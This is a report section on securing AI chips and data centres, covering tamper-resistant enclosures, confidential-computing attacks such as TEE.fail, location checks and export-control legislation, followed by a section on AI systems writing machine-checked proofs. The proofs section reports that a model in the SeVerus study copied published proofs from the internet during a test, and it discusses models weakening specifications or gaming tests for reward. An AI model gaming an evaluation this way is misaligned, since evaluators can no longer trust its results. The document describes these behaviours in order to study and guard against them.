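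No two measurements agree exactly, and heat and age shift the values, so the circuit has to correct small differences before it computes the key. The correction must be large enough to cover these shifts but small enough that a very small hole still changes the key.

FIPS 140-3, an American government standard from 2019, sets out four levels of protection for devices that store and use cryptographic keys. The physical requirements are roughly as follows.

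| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering, or locks that are hard to pick |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases the keys when someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Detection of an intrusion from any direction, immediate erasure, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

These levels apply to the device that holds the keys, which may be only one part of a server. A server could contain a level 4 device while its GPU processes decrypted weights in an ordinary metal case. Thiergart and colleagues ask for at least level 3, but only for the equipment that encrypts traffic between sites. O'Gara and colleagues suggest extending the standard to cover high-performance hardware and side-channel attacks.

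An enclosure that detects drilling may still let emissions through. RAND reports that many experts think nobody could steal a whole model by capturing these emissions, because the weights are too large and the signal carries too little information. A cryptographic key is much smaller, and researchers have extracted one from outside the room with equipment that cost $3,000. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want the machines that hold the weights to sit in racks shielded against emissions.

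### Why a secure card does not scale up to an AI rack

Much of the research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other low-power chips. Even the secure modules that banks use to protect their keys are often plug-in cards that draw at most a few tens of watts. A maker can wrap such a card in mesh, fill the gaps with resin and let the heat escape through the case.

The heat from AI chips makes a tamper-resistant enclosure harder to seal and monitor. A single chip draws hundreds of watts or more, and Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack with 72 GPUs, draws roughly 130 to 140 kilowatts. Removing all that heat with water that warms by 10°C would take nearly 200 litres a minute. The pipes have to pass through any enclosure, and someone could try to get in through each opening. Sensors inside the enclosure also have to distinguish the effects of drilling from those of a rack starting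 a heavy job.

The network is a bigger problem. Each GPU in that rack has its own 800-gigabit-per-second link to the rest of the cluster. Together, the 72 links can carry about 7 terabytes a second, enough to move a one-terabyte model out of the rack in about a seventh of a second. In that time, RAND's rate limit would allow little more than 200 bytes. Developers can't train a large model across many racks without this traffic, so the strict limit can't apply at the edge of the rack. Either the chips must encrypt everything they send one another, or the protected boundary must move out to the walls of the building, with guards replacing the mesh. Thiergart and colleagues ask for both. Each of their protected zones must sit in a single building, and large transfers between zones must travel on encrypted disks, which they admit might make training a model across several sites infeasible.

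Memory inside the rack is faster still. VentureBeat reports that AMD's competing Helios rack has 31 terabytes of memory with a total bandwidth of 1.4 petabytes a second, 200 times the traffic on those 72 links. Encrypting all the data moving to and from memory would take a lot of extra circuitry. An accelerator's memory sits in the same package as its processor, which makes it harder to tap than memory on a separate card. Thiergart and colleagues accept that data there are unencrypted during computation and ask for physical protection around them.

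Larger deployments also produce more false alarms. Suppose a company puts 100,000 GPUs into enclosures of eight, and each enclosure wrongly detects an attack once in ten years, which would be an excellent rate for one device. Across 12,500 enclosures, an average of three or four a day will erase their keys and shut down, and each shutdown can interrupt a training run. If the enclosures destroy their chips instead, the company also loses eight GPUs with each false alarm.

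Technicians have to open servers when parts fail. An enclosure could let them in with a special authorisation, but an attacker could try to steal or forge the authorisation. The operator could instead leave broken machines sealed and write them off, which is safer but wastes expensive hardware.

### What current products protect against

Nvidia has offered confidential computing on its GPUs since the H100 generation. Broadly, the main processor (CPU) sets up a protected area, the GPU switches into a protected mode, and the two encrypt what they send each other. Software elsewhere on the machine, including the operating system, then cannot read the weights or the users' text.

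In a 2024 benchmark of the H100, Zhu and colleagues found that the protection slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7 per cent, and had almost no effect with large models and long texts. Most of the delay came from moving data between the CPU and the GPU. Training across thousands of chips involves far more traffic, so the slowdown there could be quite different.

Nvidia says its newest platform, Rubin, is the first with confidential computing across a whole rack, although IFP said in March 2025 that the previous generation already had this. VentureBeat describes Nvidia as building confidential computing into every component, while AMD focuses more on open standards for connecting chips. Rubin's rack-level protection doesn't by itself cover a large training cluster, which contains many racks.

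In October 2025, academic researchers showed how much these products depend on nobody opening the case. In *TEE.fail*, they extracted secret keys, including attestation keys, from fully updated servers with Intel and AMD processors. They also used those keys to undermine Nvidia's protection, so that AI workloads could run with no protected area while the attestation still looked genuine. The Hacker News (2025) puts the cost of the equipment at under $1,000. Earlier estimates for such equipment were around $170,000.

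Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had become public a few weeks earlier. According to SecurityWeek, those worked only on an older type of memory, while TEE.fail works on the type current servers use. Intel and AMD both published advisories. Neither company intends its product to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix.

These attacks require physical access to the server. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, as Schneier notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. The machine's owner has both. Confidential computing is therefore still useful to a customer who trusts a cloud company's physical security but not all of its software. It provides much weaker evidence when the owner is the one being checked, as in IFP's plan for foreign data centres to prove what their chips have been doing.

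The weak point in Nvidia's case was the CPU. Thiergart and colleagues make the same criticism of Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, because Blackwell GPUs rely on the CPU's protected area to isolate their memory and verify their code. Rubin racks use Nvidia's own CPUs, which the 2025 researchers did not test, so their results may not apply to Rubin. They still could, because the commercial products that Thiergart and colleagues reviewed come with no guarantee against physical attacks.

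### What is missing, and who is working on it

Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to protect itself. It would have its own key and storage for secrets, control access to its own memory whatever the host computer does, encrypt its traffic with other accelerators, and run only authorised code. Data would stay encrypted until it was inside the accelerator. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, shows that engineers can design a system that doesn't require trusting the CPU.

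Even authorised code can leak data if an attacker combines several permitted operations, and Thiergart and colleagues found nothing in current products that prevents this. Ascend-CC checks the sequence of operations as well as each individual operation. Alternatively, a company could allow only a few large operations that it has verified can't leak data even in combination. This doesn't require the chip maker's help, but it makes the company's own software harder to write.

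Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the things engineers still have to design and manufacture, along with on-chip tamper protection and thoroughly vetted, open designs for secure boot and confidential computing. O'Gara and colleagues say that existing protections have not been tested extensively on the kind of chips used to train AI. They suggest starting with programmable chips if AI chipmakers won't cooperate.

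Several organisations are working on parts of the problem, but they have mostly published chip features, designs and standards rather than a finished server that erases its keys when someone breaks in. Nvidia is extending encryption from the chip to the rack. The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to its draft. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (July 2026) covers threats and security gaps, and is close to what IFP had asked NIST for the year before.

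RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) makes the most optimistic claim, that companies could now use proven technology to build an SL5 data center for running finished models. In 2024, RAND had said SL5 was not yet possible. The proposed building would use one-way data links and formally verified components. To reach SL5, it would also have few connections, software that doesn't change and very restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency services and pilot projects rather than general use. The design is still a proposal, and RAND advises starting detailed design and prototypes.

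A grid control room could probably accept those restrictions because its model answers a narrow range of questions for a few operators, but they would not work for a laboratory that trains new models, where researchers constantly change the software and chips exchange huge amounts of data. Better protection for training has to come from the chips themselves. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such features take years to develop and that buyers must demand them while a chip is still being designed.

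Engineers may be able to fit an enclosure to existing chips, which is a reason to favour the prize contest that IFP proposed. The judges would need to test each entry around a server running at full power, with coolant and network cables passing through the enclosure, because one that protects only an idle server would just be a larger version of the secure card. They would also need to count false alarms over months and test the enclosure's resistance to a hired team of attackers.

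## What secured AI chips would be used for

O'Gara and colleagues note that chip security has mostly protected users from outsiders, whereas monitoring treats the users themselves as possible attackers. A grid company that buys a tamper-resistant enclosure to protect its model from thieves will maintain the enclosure, report damage and keep strangers out of the machine room. But if a government requires the same enclosure so that it can use the chip to monitor the company, the company becomes the most likely attacker, and it already controls the machine and the building and has plenty of time.

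Secured chips could protect their owners from thieves, which few people object to. They could also enforce rules on their owners, especially the American export controls that restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, and this use is disputed. Proposals for enforcement range from chips that prove their location to chips that stop working without permission.

### Locating a chip by timing its reply

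Location verification starts with a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server. As in attestation, the server sends the chip a random number to sign with its private key, but it also measures how long the reply takes. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. In 10 milliseconds a signal can cover at most 2,000 km there and back, so a chip that replies in that time is within 1,000 km of the server:

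distance ≤ (200 km/ms × 10 ms) / 2 = 1,000 km

If the server is in Singapore, this rules out China, because even the southern island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away. A reply after 25 milliseconds would not rule it out, because the chip could then be up to 2,500 km away.

The limit is usually loose. If a chip is 400 km away, but the cable takes a 700 km route and the network equipment and signing add 3 milliseconds, the reply takes 10 milliseconds and the server can conclude only that the chip is within 1,000 km. Detours, congestion and deliberate stalling can only make a chip seem farther away, so stalling doesn't help a smuggler if the regulator treats any chip it can't place outside China as suspect. But an honest owner with a poor connection may also come under suspicion. Using several servers helps, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap.

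O'Gara and colleagues describe one way to make a chip seem nearer than it is. Some methods convert delay into distance using typical internet speeds instead of the physical maximum, so a faster connection can mislead them. If ordinary traffic covers only 100 km per millisecond, a chip that replies in 10 milliseconds would be judged to be 500 km away, but with a private, direct cable it could be 1,000 km away. Taking many measurements from many servers makes this deception harder. Using the physical maximum prevents it, but widens the circle in which the chip could be. To allow for radio and satellite links, which carry signals at about 300,000 km per second, the limit for a 10-millisecond reply would have to be 1,500 km.

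Suppose a smuggler moves the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, and leaves a small computer in Singapore to receive the server's messages. If the key is still only inside the chip, the small computer has to forward each message to Shenzhen and wait for the answer, which adds at least 26 milliseconds. If the smuggler has copied the key, the small computer can sign the message itself, and the chip still appears to be in Singapore. The check therefore depends on keeping the key secret, and TEE.fail showed that such keys can be extracted from current servers with cheap equipment.

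Accuracy also depends on geography. Hanoi is only about 150 km from the Chinese border, so even a server right beside a data centre there would need a reply within 1.5 milliseconds. If an operator keeps a machine offline for security, it can't reply at all. O'Gara and colleagues leave this conflict between security and location checks as an open question.

A location check also doesn't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia without importing anything, which is why the Commerce Department issued a separate rule on remote access in November 2026.

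### Meters, licences and monitoring devices

Other proposals would check what chips do, or limit it.

| Proposal | What it measures | What the checker learns | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Reply time | A chip's rough position | Nvidia software that estimates location partly from network delay |
| Workload verification | Operations, data traffic or programs run | A total, a type of work or the answer to an agreed question | Usage counters and protected areas in current chips, but no complete system for a large cluster |
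| Offline licensing | Work done under the current licence | Roughly how much each chip is used | Paid licences that unlock features on some Intel chips; early research for AI chips |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Data passing between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Designs, with much of the hardware still to be built |

The least intrusive form of workload verification is a signed count of operations. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, roughly what an Nvidia H100 sustains in training, 100,000 chips would reach that threshold in 29 days. The regulator would see the total but not the model or its data. But a developer could leave some chips out of the report or split the work between data centres, so the regulator also needs to know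 which chips worked together.

Software could instead recognise training from patterns such as thousands of chips running steadily near full speed and exchanging data at regular intervals. A developer could disguise these patterns with useless calculations, but those would take up expensive computing time.

More detailed checks would cover the work itself, such as whether the training data included material on building weapons or whether the developer had run a required safety test. A program inside a protected area would examine the data and release only the answer. IFP wants this kind of check for foreign data centres with Chinese customers. Such checks are difficult in a large cluster because only some of the chips handle the input data, so a reliable answer has to combine evidence from many machines.

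A related idea is to limit how many chips can work together. The maker could sell them in fixed sets with fast connections inside each set and slow ones outside, or each chip could block data exchange with more than a permitted number of others. In one common way of training, each group of chips works on its own share of the data, and the groups then average their results. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an attacker could get around these limits by breaking into a few devices and using them to pass those averages between groups that are supposed to be separate, without breaking into the other chips.

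Offline licensing goes beyond reporting by limiting how much work a chip can do. The regulator issues a digital licence for a certain amount of work, and the chip slows down or stops when it reaches that limit. The work could be measured in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor, which are relatively easy to count. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, 30 days of continuous work is about 3.9 × 10¹⁵ cycles, so a chip stolen with a fresh 30-day licence would be fully usable for a month at most. Shorter licences would leave a thief less time, but honest owners would have to renew more often.

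The chip makes three checks before it accepts a licence. It checks the regulator's signature, so that owners can't write their own licences. It compares the licence number with the last one it used, so that an old licence can't be reused. It also checks that the licence was issued for that chip, so that the same licence can't unlock others.

The chip needs to store only the regulator's public key, so this scheme, unlike a location check, doesn't depend on a secret inside the chip. Cheating requires altering the stored key, the meter or the mechanism that slows the chip. However, anyone who stole the regulator's private key could license every chip in the world, and a regulator could shut down law-abiding owners by refusing to renew their license.

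Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would do the checking in a separate device beside the chip, using rules the parties could update after the sale. Baker and colleagues give them as an example of a network tap, which intercepts the data chips exchange and checks it for discrepancies with what the owner has declared. Because the device is separate, its designers can build it for security rather than speed, and some versions could fit existing chips, though the strongest would need new hardware around the chip. Nobody yet has a proven way to tell from the traffic that a cluster ran only the work its owner declared.

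### Why treaties need more than export controls do

Because smugglers want to make money and avoid prison, regulators can succeed without making chips unbreakable, as long as tampering costs more than it earns or leads to arrests. Suppose a smuggled chip brings an extra $10,000. Smugglers will stop if copying its key costs $20,000, but not if it costs $1,000. Regulators can also visit the site, stop further sales and investigate chips that stop responding.

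None of this works well against a government that has signed an agreement to limit its AI development and wants to cheat. Such a government can study the chips for years in its own laboratories, it controls who enters its data centres, and it may accept almost any expense for a military advantage. The other side won't accept limits on itself unless it is confident that it would notice cheating.

China also has little reason to trust what an American chip reports, and the United States would have the same doubts about a Chinese one. This is an argument for using monitoring devices that both sides have inspected. Baker and colleagues also suggest measuring a data centre's power use and having a small trusted cluster repeat samples of the declared work. If the declared work is genuine but accounts for only half the computing that the power readings imply, the owner has hidden the rest.

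They combine these technical methods with whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. In principle, each of their six approaches could verify compliance on its own. But they expect that states could get around the technical ones for now, so the methods that rely on people are the most readily available.

How tamper-resistant the hardware must be also depends on what it is for. If it only verifies an agreement, it doesn't have to keep a determined state out, as long as the state can't hide the break-in. The other side can then treat the tampering as a violation, much as inspectors treat a refusal to cooperate under nuclear agreements. But a licence that shuts chips down has to work even if the owner no longer cares about being caught.

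### From conditional exports to the Chip Security Act

IFP proposed that when the government tightens export controls, it should exempt chips with features that hinder smuggling or misuse, such as location checks. Chip makers would then have a commercial reason to add these features. IFP cited as precedent a 2016 rule that exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. Large American cloud companies now advertise that they meet that standard.

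IFP first targeted an exception that let companies in most countries buy up to 1,700 advanced chips without an export licence. Smugglers could use 60 shell companies to obtain about 100,000 chips, as many as the largest data centres had at the time. IFP wanted a much lower limit for buyers in suspected smuggling centres, but they could still buy up to 1,700 if the additional chips had location checks or similar protection. The exception was part of a January 2025 rule that the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would rescind, but other limits could also be relaxed for chips with such protection.

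The Chip Security Act would require security mechanisms on exported chips. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in May 2025, and FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, lists a Senate version from Tom Cotton, a Republican. The original text also presents secured chips as a way to loosen export controls and send larger shipments to partner countries (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, by a vote of 42 to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said at the time that exporters needed confidence that the chips wouldn't reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

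It was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress had not published or passed the final defence bill, although it has passed one every year for half a century. Eastland's sources said the chip measures had changed little.

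The version offered in June, Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, is therefore probably a good guide. It gives the Commerce Department one year to require that exported AI data-centre chips have a "chip security mechanism" that reliably shows whether somebody has diverted them. The mechanism doesn't have to be in the chip, and can be a periodic inspection, a statement from a trusted American company that all the chips are accounted for, or a timed reply to a landmark server. Commerce may set different requirements for different regions and buyers, and may waive them if they burden American competitiveness too much.

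The June text neither directs nor forbids Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing (which disables a chip outside a permitted area) or location checks that need physical changes to the chip. Two years after the law takes effect, Commerce must report on stronger mechanisms, including what it would cost an attacker to defeat them on a large scale. It then has up to two more years to require them.

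Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, considers these deadlines far too long. The first was 180 days in the original bill. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company could prepare for them. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion article in favour of the bill, describes a prosecution that supports this concern. The defendants allegedly put dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another. An inspector who made each machine sign a random number would catch this, provided the keys were still secret.

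The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031, enough for ten additional staff to write rules, process licences and prepare reports. That leaves little capacity for inspecting data centres abroad, so exporters and their customers would do most of the checking.

### The dispute over back doors

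In 2025 Nvidia argued publicly that building a back door or kill switch into a chip would create a weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. This is a strong argument against remote shutdown. If the grid company's chips obeyed a shutdown command, an attacker who could forge it could shut them down without planting a backdoor in the model or opening the case. The same attack could reach every customer with that kind of chip.

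The concern that attackers could exploit such a control is much weaker for a location check. Chips that support attestation already give signed answers, so timing those answers adds little for an attacker to exploit. Someone who broke into the landmark server could learn where the chips were or report false locations for them, which is serious but wouldn't switch off a power grid's computers.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, also questioned whether tracking would work, calling the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't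 respond to the magazine.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software shows that reporting a chip's location doesn't require a kill switch. Introduced in December 2025, it collects data on the condition and location of a customer's GPUs. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the software estimates location from GPU data and network delays. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, explains that customers install it themselves, that outsiders can inspect its code, and that it can't disable a chip. Jacobs also points out that voluntary software would do little against smuggling, because smugglers wouldn't install it.

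Nvidia has since made the software compulsory for some customers. In November 2026, as Congress investigated how its chips were reaching China, Nvidia reportedly began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to enrol if they wanted official partner status. On 30 November it extended the requirement to all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. It also promised inspections after delivery. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia has not disclosed penalties for refusing.

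TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia has given no timetable and has not said how it will verify locations during government audits. The software can cryptographically confirm the identity of Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not of the older Hopper chips. The rule for neoclouds also doesn't cover a shell company that buys servers and never rents them out.

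Privacy concerns also depend on what is measured. The location of a large data centre is rarely a secret, but detailed records of its workload could reveal when a company is training a new model and how large the model is. O'Gara and colleagues warn that regulators with too much information or control could hold back legitimate business or infringe on personal freedoms. They propose limiting the information that leaves the chip and protecting it after it is received. Baker and colleagues add that no single party should be able to order an enforcement action. Huizenga's text directs Commerce to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when it considers stronger mechanisms, and to allow for countries that restrict sending data abroad.

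Foreign buyers may still distrust the chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied. IFP says that security features must not introduce insecure "back doors" or "kill switches" that would erode trust in American technology. Yet it also names offline licensing as a possible future condition for larger exports, which would mean that a chip stops working if the American government declines to renew its licence. To a buyer, that is a kill switch, even if it is well protected from hackers. IFP's position would be easier to defend if it covered only location and workload checks.

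The sponsors reply that buyers will get more chips in return. That would be a reasonable bargain for a company in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, which might otherwise face stricter limits. But the June text makes the security mechanisms compulsory and asks Commerce only for recommendations on loosening the controls. O'Gara and colleagues expect governments to want extremely high confidence before they relax anything. IFP's version gives foreign buyers a better reason to accept the security feature, because the exemption comes with it.

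## How AI systems write machine-checked proofs

A chip that checks a licence or answers a location request relies on software, and a bug in that software can defeat the protection around it. Engineers mostly look for bugs by testing, which covers only the inputs they try. A proof can cover every possible input, but until recently experts had to write proofs by hand, and few projects could afford that.

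In formal verification, the program is the code that will run, and the specification is a precise statement of what it must and must not do. The proof is a series of logical steps from the program's text to the conclusion that the program meets the specification. The checker is separate software that tests whether each step follows from a fixed set of rules.

Finding a proof can take years, but checking one is mechanical, so it doesn't matter who wrote it. If the checker is sound, meaning it never accepts a proof of something false, the worst a careless or even hostile author can do is submit a proof that it rejects. The checker can also be small enough for people to examine closely. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) point out that Isabelle, the proof assistant they used, can write out its proofs in a form that a small, simple program can check independently.

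This works only if the AI system can change only the proof. A system that can edit the files might weaken the specification, change the program, or add an assumption from which anything follows. In *SeVerus*, Silva, Afonso and colleagues (2026) therefore used a second program that rejected a submission if the executable code differed by a single byte, if the specification had changed, or if the proof relied on an unproved assumption. In 11 attempts during a preliminary run, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol downloaded the original proofs from the internet and copied them. Copying invalidates a test of ability, but it wouldn't harm users of the software, because the copied proofs are still valid.

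### A bug in the middle of a search

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by looking at the middle item and discarding the half that can't contain the value. If low and high are the positions of the first and last remaining items, the obvious formula for the middle position is (low + high)/2, rounded down. This formula is always right in ordinary arithmetic.

A signed 32-bit integer, however, can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If low is 1,500,000,000 and high is 2,000,000,000, both numbers fit but their sum, 3,500,000,000, doesn't. Many machines then wrap around by subtracting 2³², which gives −794,967,296, and half of that is −397,483,648. The program looks for an item at that negative position and either crashes or reads unrelated memory. The sum can overflow only if high is at least 1,073,741,824, so a tester would need a list of more than a billion items to see the bug.

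Let M stand for 2,147,483,647. The specification requires that, whenever 0 ≤ low ≤ high ≤ M, the program returns a position m between low and high, and that no calculation along the way leaves the permitted range. A verification tool turns the program and the specification into proof obligations, which are statements that must all be true if the program is correct. For the obvious formula, one of them is:

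0 ≤ low ≤ high ≤ M ⟹ low + high ≤ M

The two numbers above are a counterexample, so nobody can prove this, and a sound checker will reject every attempt. The usual correction is:

m = low + (high − low)/2

In the example, the difference is 500,000,000, half of it is 250,000,000, and m is 1,750,000,000. The new obligations are all provable:

1. The difference high − low lies between 0 and M, because low is neither negative nor greater than high.
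2. Half the difference, rounded down, lies between 0 and high − low.
3. Adding that half to low therefore gives at least low and at most low + (high − low), which is high, and high is at most M.

These three lines cover about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pairs of numbers. A computer that tested a billion pairs a second would need 73 years. In the proof assistant Lean, the central claim looks like this:

```
theorem midpoint (low high : Nat) (h : low ≤ high) :
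    low ≤ low + (high - low) / 2 ∧
    low + (high - low) / 2 ≤ high := by omega
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement, which an untrusted author must not change. The last two words are the proof. They call a built-in procedure for arithmetic on whole numbers. `Nat` means a whole number from zero upwards with no maximum, so the theorem covers numbers of any size, not only those that fit in 32 bits. The result still fits in 32 bits because it is no larger than `high`, which also fits.

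Proving the whole search correct takes more thought because it needs an invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats. Here the invariant is that if the value is in the list, it lies between low and high. The proof must also show that the search ends, which it does because each pass discards at least the middle item. The invariant appears in neither the program nor the specification, so somebody has to think of it, and much of the work of verification is finding such statements.

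### What seL4 cost to prove by hand

The microkernel seL4 is the standard example of how much labour this takes. A kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a bug in it can compromise everything else on the machine. seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, which is tiny for an operating system. Klein and colleagues proved that the C code always behaves as an abstract description of the kernel allows. They first wrote an intermediate version that could run but was simpler than the C, then proved that it followed the abstract description and that the C followed the intermediate version.

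About 80 per cent of the properties they proved concerned invariants. Suppose the kernel keeps a list of waiting tasks, in which each entry points to the next and the next points back. The proof must show that the functions which edit the list keep these links intact, and that no other operation in the kernel damages them. A new invariant can therefore require more proof work throughout the code.

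According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covered 7,500 lines of C and ran to 200,000 lines. The whole project, including design and programming, took about 25 person-years. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the proof effort alone at about 20 person-years. That is about 27 lines of proof for each verified line of code, and about one and a half verified lines per person per working day of proof effort. At the same rate, proving a million lines of grid software correct would take roughly 2,700 person-years. A second project should go faster, since the seL4 team also had to invent methods and tools, but not fast enough to make verification on that scale affordable.

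The seL4 proofs also need continuing work. *PROMISE* (2026) counts about 66,900 theorem-style statements in 2,016 files of the current proofs. The seL4 Foundation reports that the firm Proofcraft had already proved the seL4 kernel's correctness and integrity on 64-bit Arm processors, and has now proved that the kernel also stops programs there from learning information without authorisation.

Many of the individual theorems are short. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives an example that experts proved in three steps, but to write those steps they had to know which of tens of thousands of earlier results to use.

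### The propose-and-check loop

An AI system gets the program, the specification and a list of what remains to be proved, then proposes a proof step. If the checker accepts the step, it returns a shorter or simpler list. If not, the checker returns an error as text, and the system tries something else. Some systems write a complete proof first and then repair it in the same way.

The author's task depends on the tool. In Lean or Isabelle, the author writes the steps, often with the help of automated procedures. Dafny and the Rust verifier Verus pass the obligations to an automatic solver, and the author adds hints where the solver gets stuck. *AlgoVeri* (2026) calls these hints "ghost" instructions because they guide the prover but have no effect when the program runs. For the binary search, the main hint would be the invariant.

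*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a large version of the loop built at Amazon Web Services. It uses Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with no extra training. The model can start copies of itself to try a different approach or to prove a lemma, a smaller result used in the main proof. A copy may fail dozens of times, but it needs to report only the finished lemma, so its failed attempts don't take up space in the limited amount of text the main copy can keep in view. The hardest proofs used more than 300 copies.

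EasyProver also tries many candidate steps at once. In one example, the records of the trials were about 30,000 tokens long, while the successful step that the model received was about 30. The system may prove either the original statement or its negation, so it can show that a claim is false instead of searching indefinitely for a proof that doesn't exist.

Accepted proofs can become training data. Zhang and colleagues started from human proofs, broke the seL4 material into about 200,000 steps with a written explanation for each, and trained a small model to produce both the steps and the explanations. In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own examples by attempting many problems, and training adjusts its weights to make rewarded attempts more likely.

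This method needs a reliable way to decide which attempts to reward. If a model proves a difficult lemma once in a hundred attempts, a sound checker can pick out the one success without anyone reading the other 99. If an unreliable grader also passed 1 per cent of the wrong attempts, about half of the work it rewarded would be wrong, and the model would be trained on those errors. Software tests have this weakness, because a model can learn to produce the expected answers without solving the problem. Ganguly and colleagues note that checking a proof also takes little computation, so a computer can grade enormous numbers of attempts.

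A checker's feedback shows whether a step is valid, but not whether it helps complete the proof, and a bad way of dividing up a proof may become apparent only much later. A model that never succeeds receives no reward, so it needs easier problems first. The rewards also encourage the model to prove the statement it was given, even if it isn't the statement people wanted proved.

### Results in mathematics

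IFP's best evidence when it made its proposal in March 2025 was DeepSeek's progress on mathematical benchmarks. Those benchmarks are now nearly useless for measuring progress. PutnamBench contains 672 problems from an undergraduate competition. In the results Ganguly and colleagues collected, Goedel-Prover-V2, a leading prover in 2025, had solved 13 per cent of them with 184 attempts at each. By October 2026 EasyProver had solved 669 in a single run, as well as all six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Other systems report 100 per cent on PutnamBench. Claude may have seen informal solutions to some of these problems in training, which would make the scores less impressive, but the proofs are valid either way.

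Research problems are a harder test because nobody has the answers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They fall into 372 families of related results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

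OpenAI published Lean versions of "many" of the proofs. It gave no number in its announcement, but promised to publish more as it obtains them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports OpenAI's warning that some results without Lean versions could contain problems. It also lists two exceptions to the procedure behind most of the results. One is a claim about the Riemann zeta function, where people edited the write-up for readability. The other is a proof of the Hodge Conjecture for a class of objects called CM abelian varieties.

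Only some of the claims in the release have Lean proofs. For those, a mathematician can run the checker and then concentrate on whether the formal statement and its definitions match the intended problem. This can take expertise in an advanced field, but it takes much less time than checking every step. For the others, reviewers have to read the whole argument, which takes months or years for major results. International Business Times reported that mathematicians had not confirmed the famous claims.

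Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an independent panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power used. OpenAI gave estimates of the computing power and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families of results. According to International Business Times, OpenAI published neither the prompts nor the model's name. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the experiment, though they can recheck any of the Lean proofs without OpenAI's help.

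### Results in software

*P³* (2026) sorts software benchmarks by whether the model has to write only the proof, the program and its proof, or the specification as well. A high score on one kind of task is weak evidence of ability on the others. *VeriContest* (2026), a set of 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust, tests all three. In May 2026 GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.51 per cent of the problems, but correct specifications for 57.16 per cent and correct proofs for 13.82 per cent. It completed the entire task for 6.76 per cent.

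A month later, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, reported proofs for 725 of 782 programs, or 92.7 per cent, on the older DafnyBench. Their system uses the verifier's messages to repair its work repeatedly. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the problems and verification tools differ. On DafnyBench, the model gets the program and its specification and only has to supply the proof.

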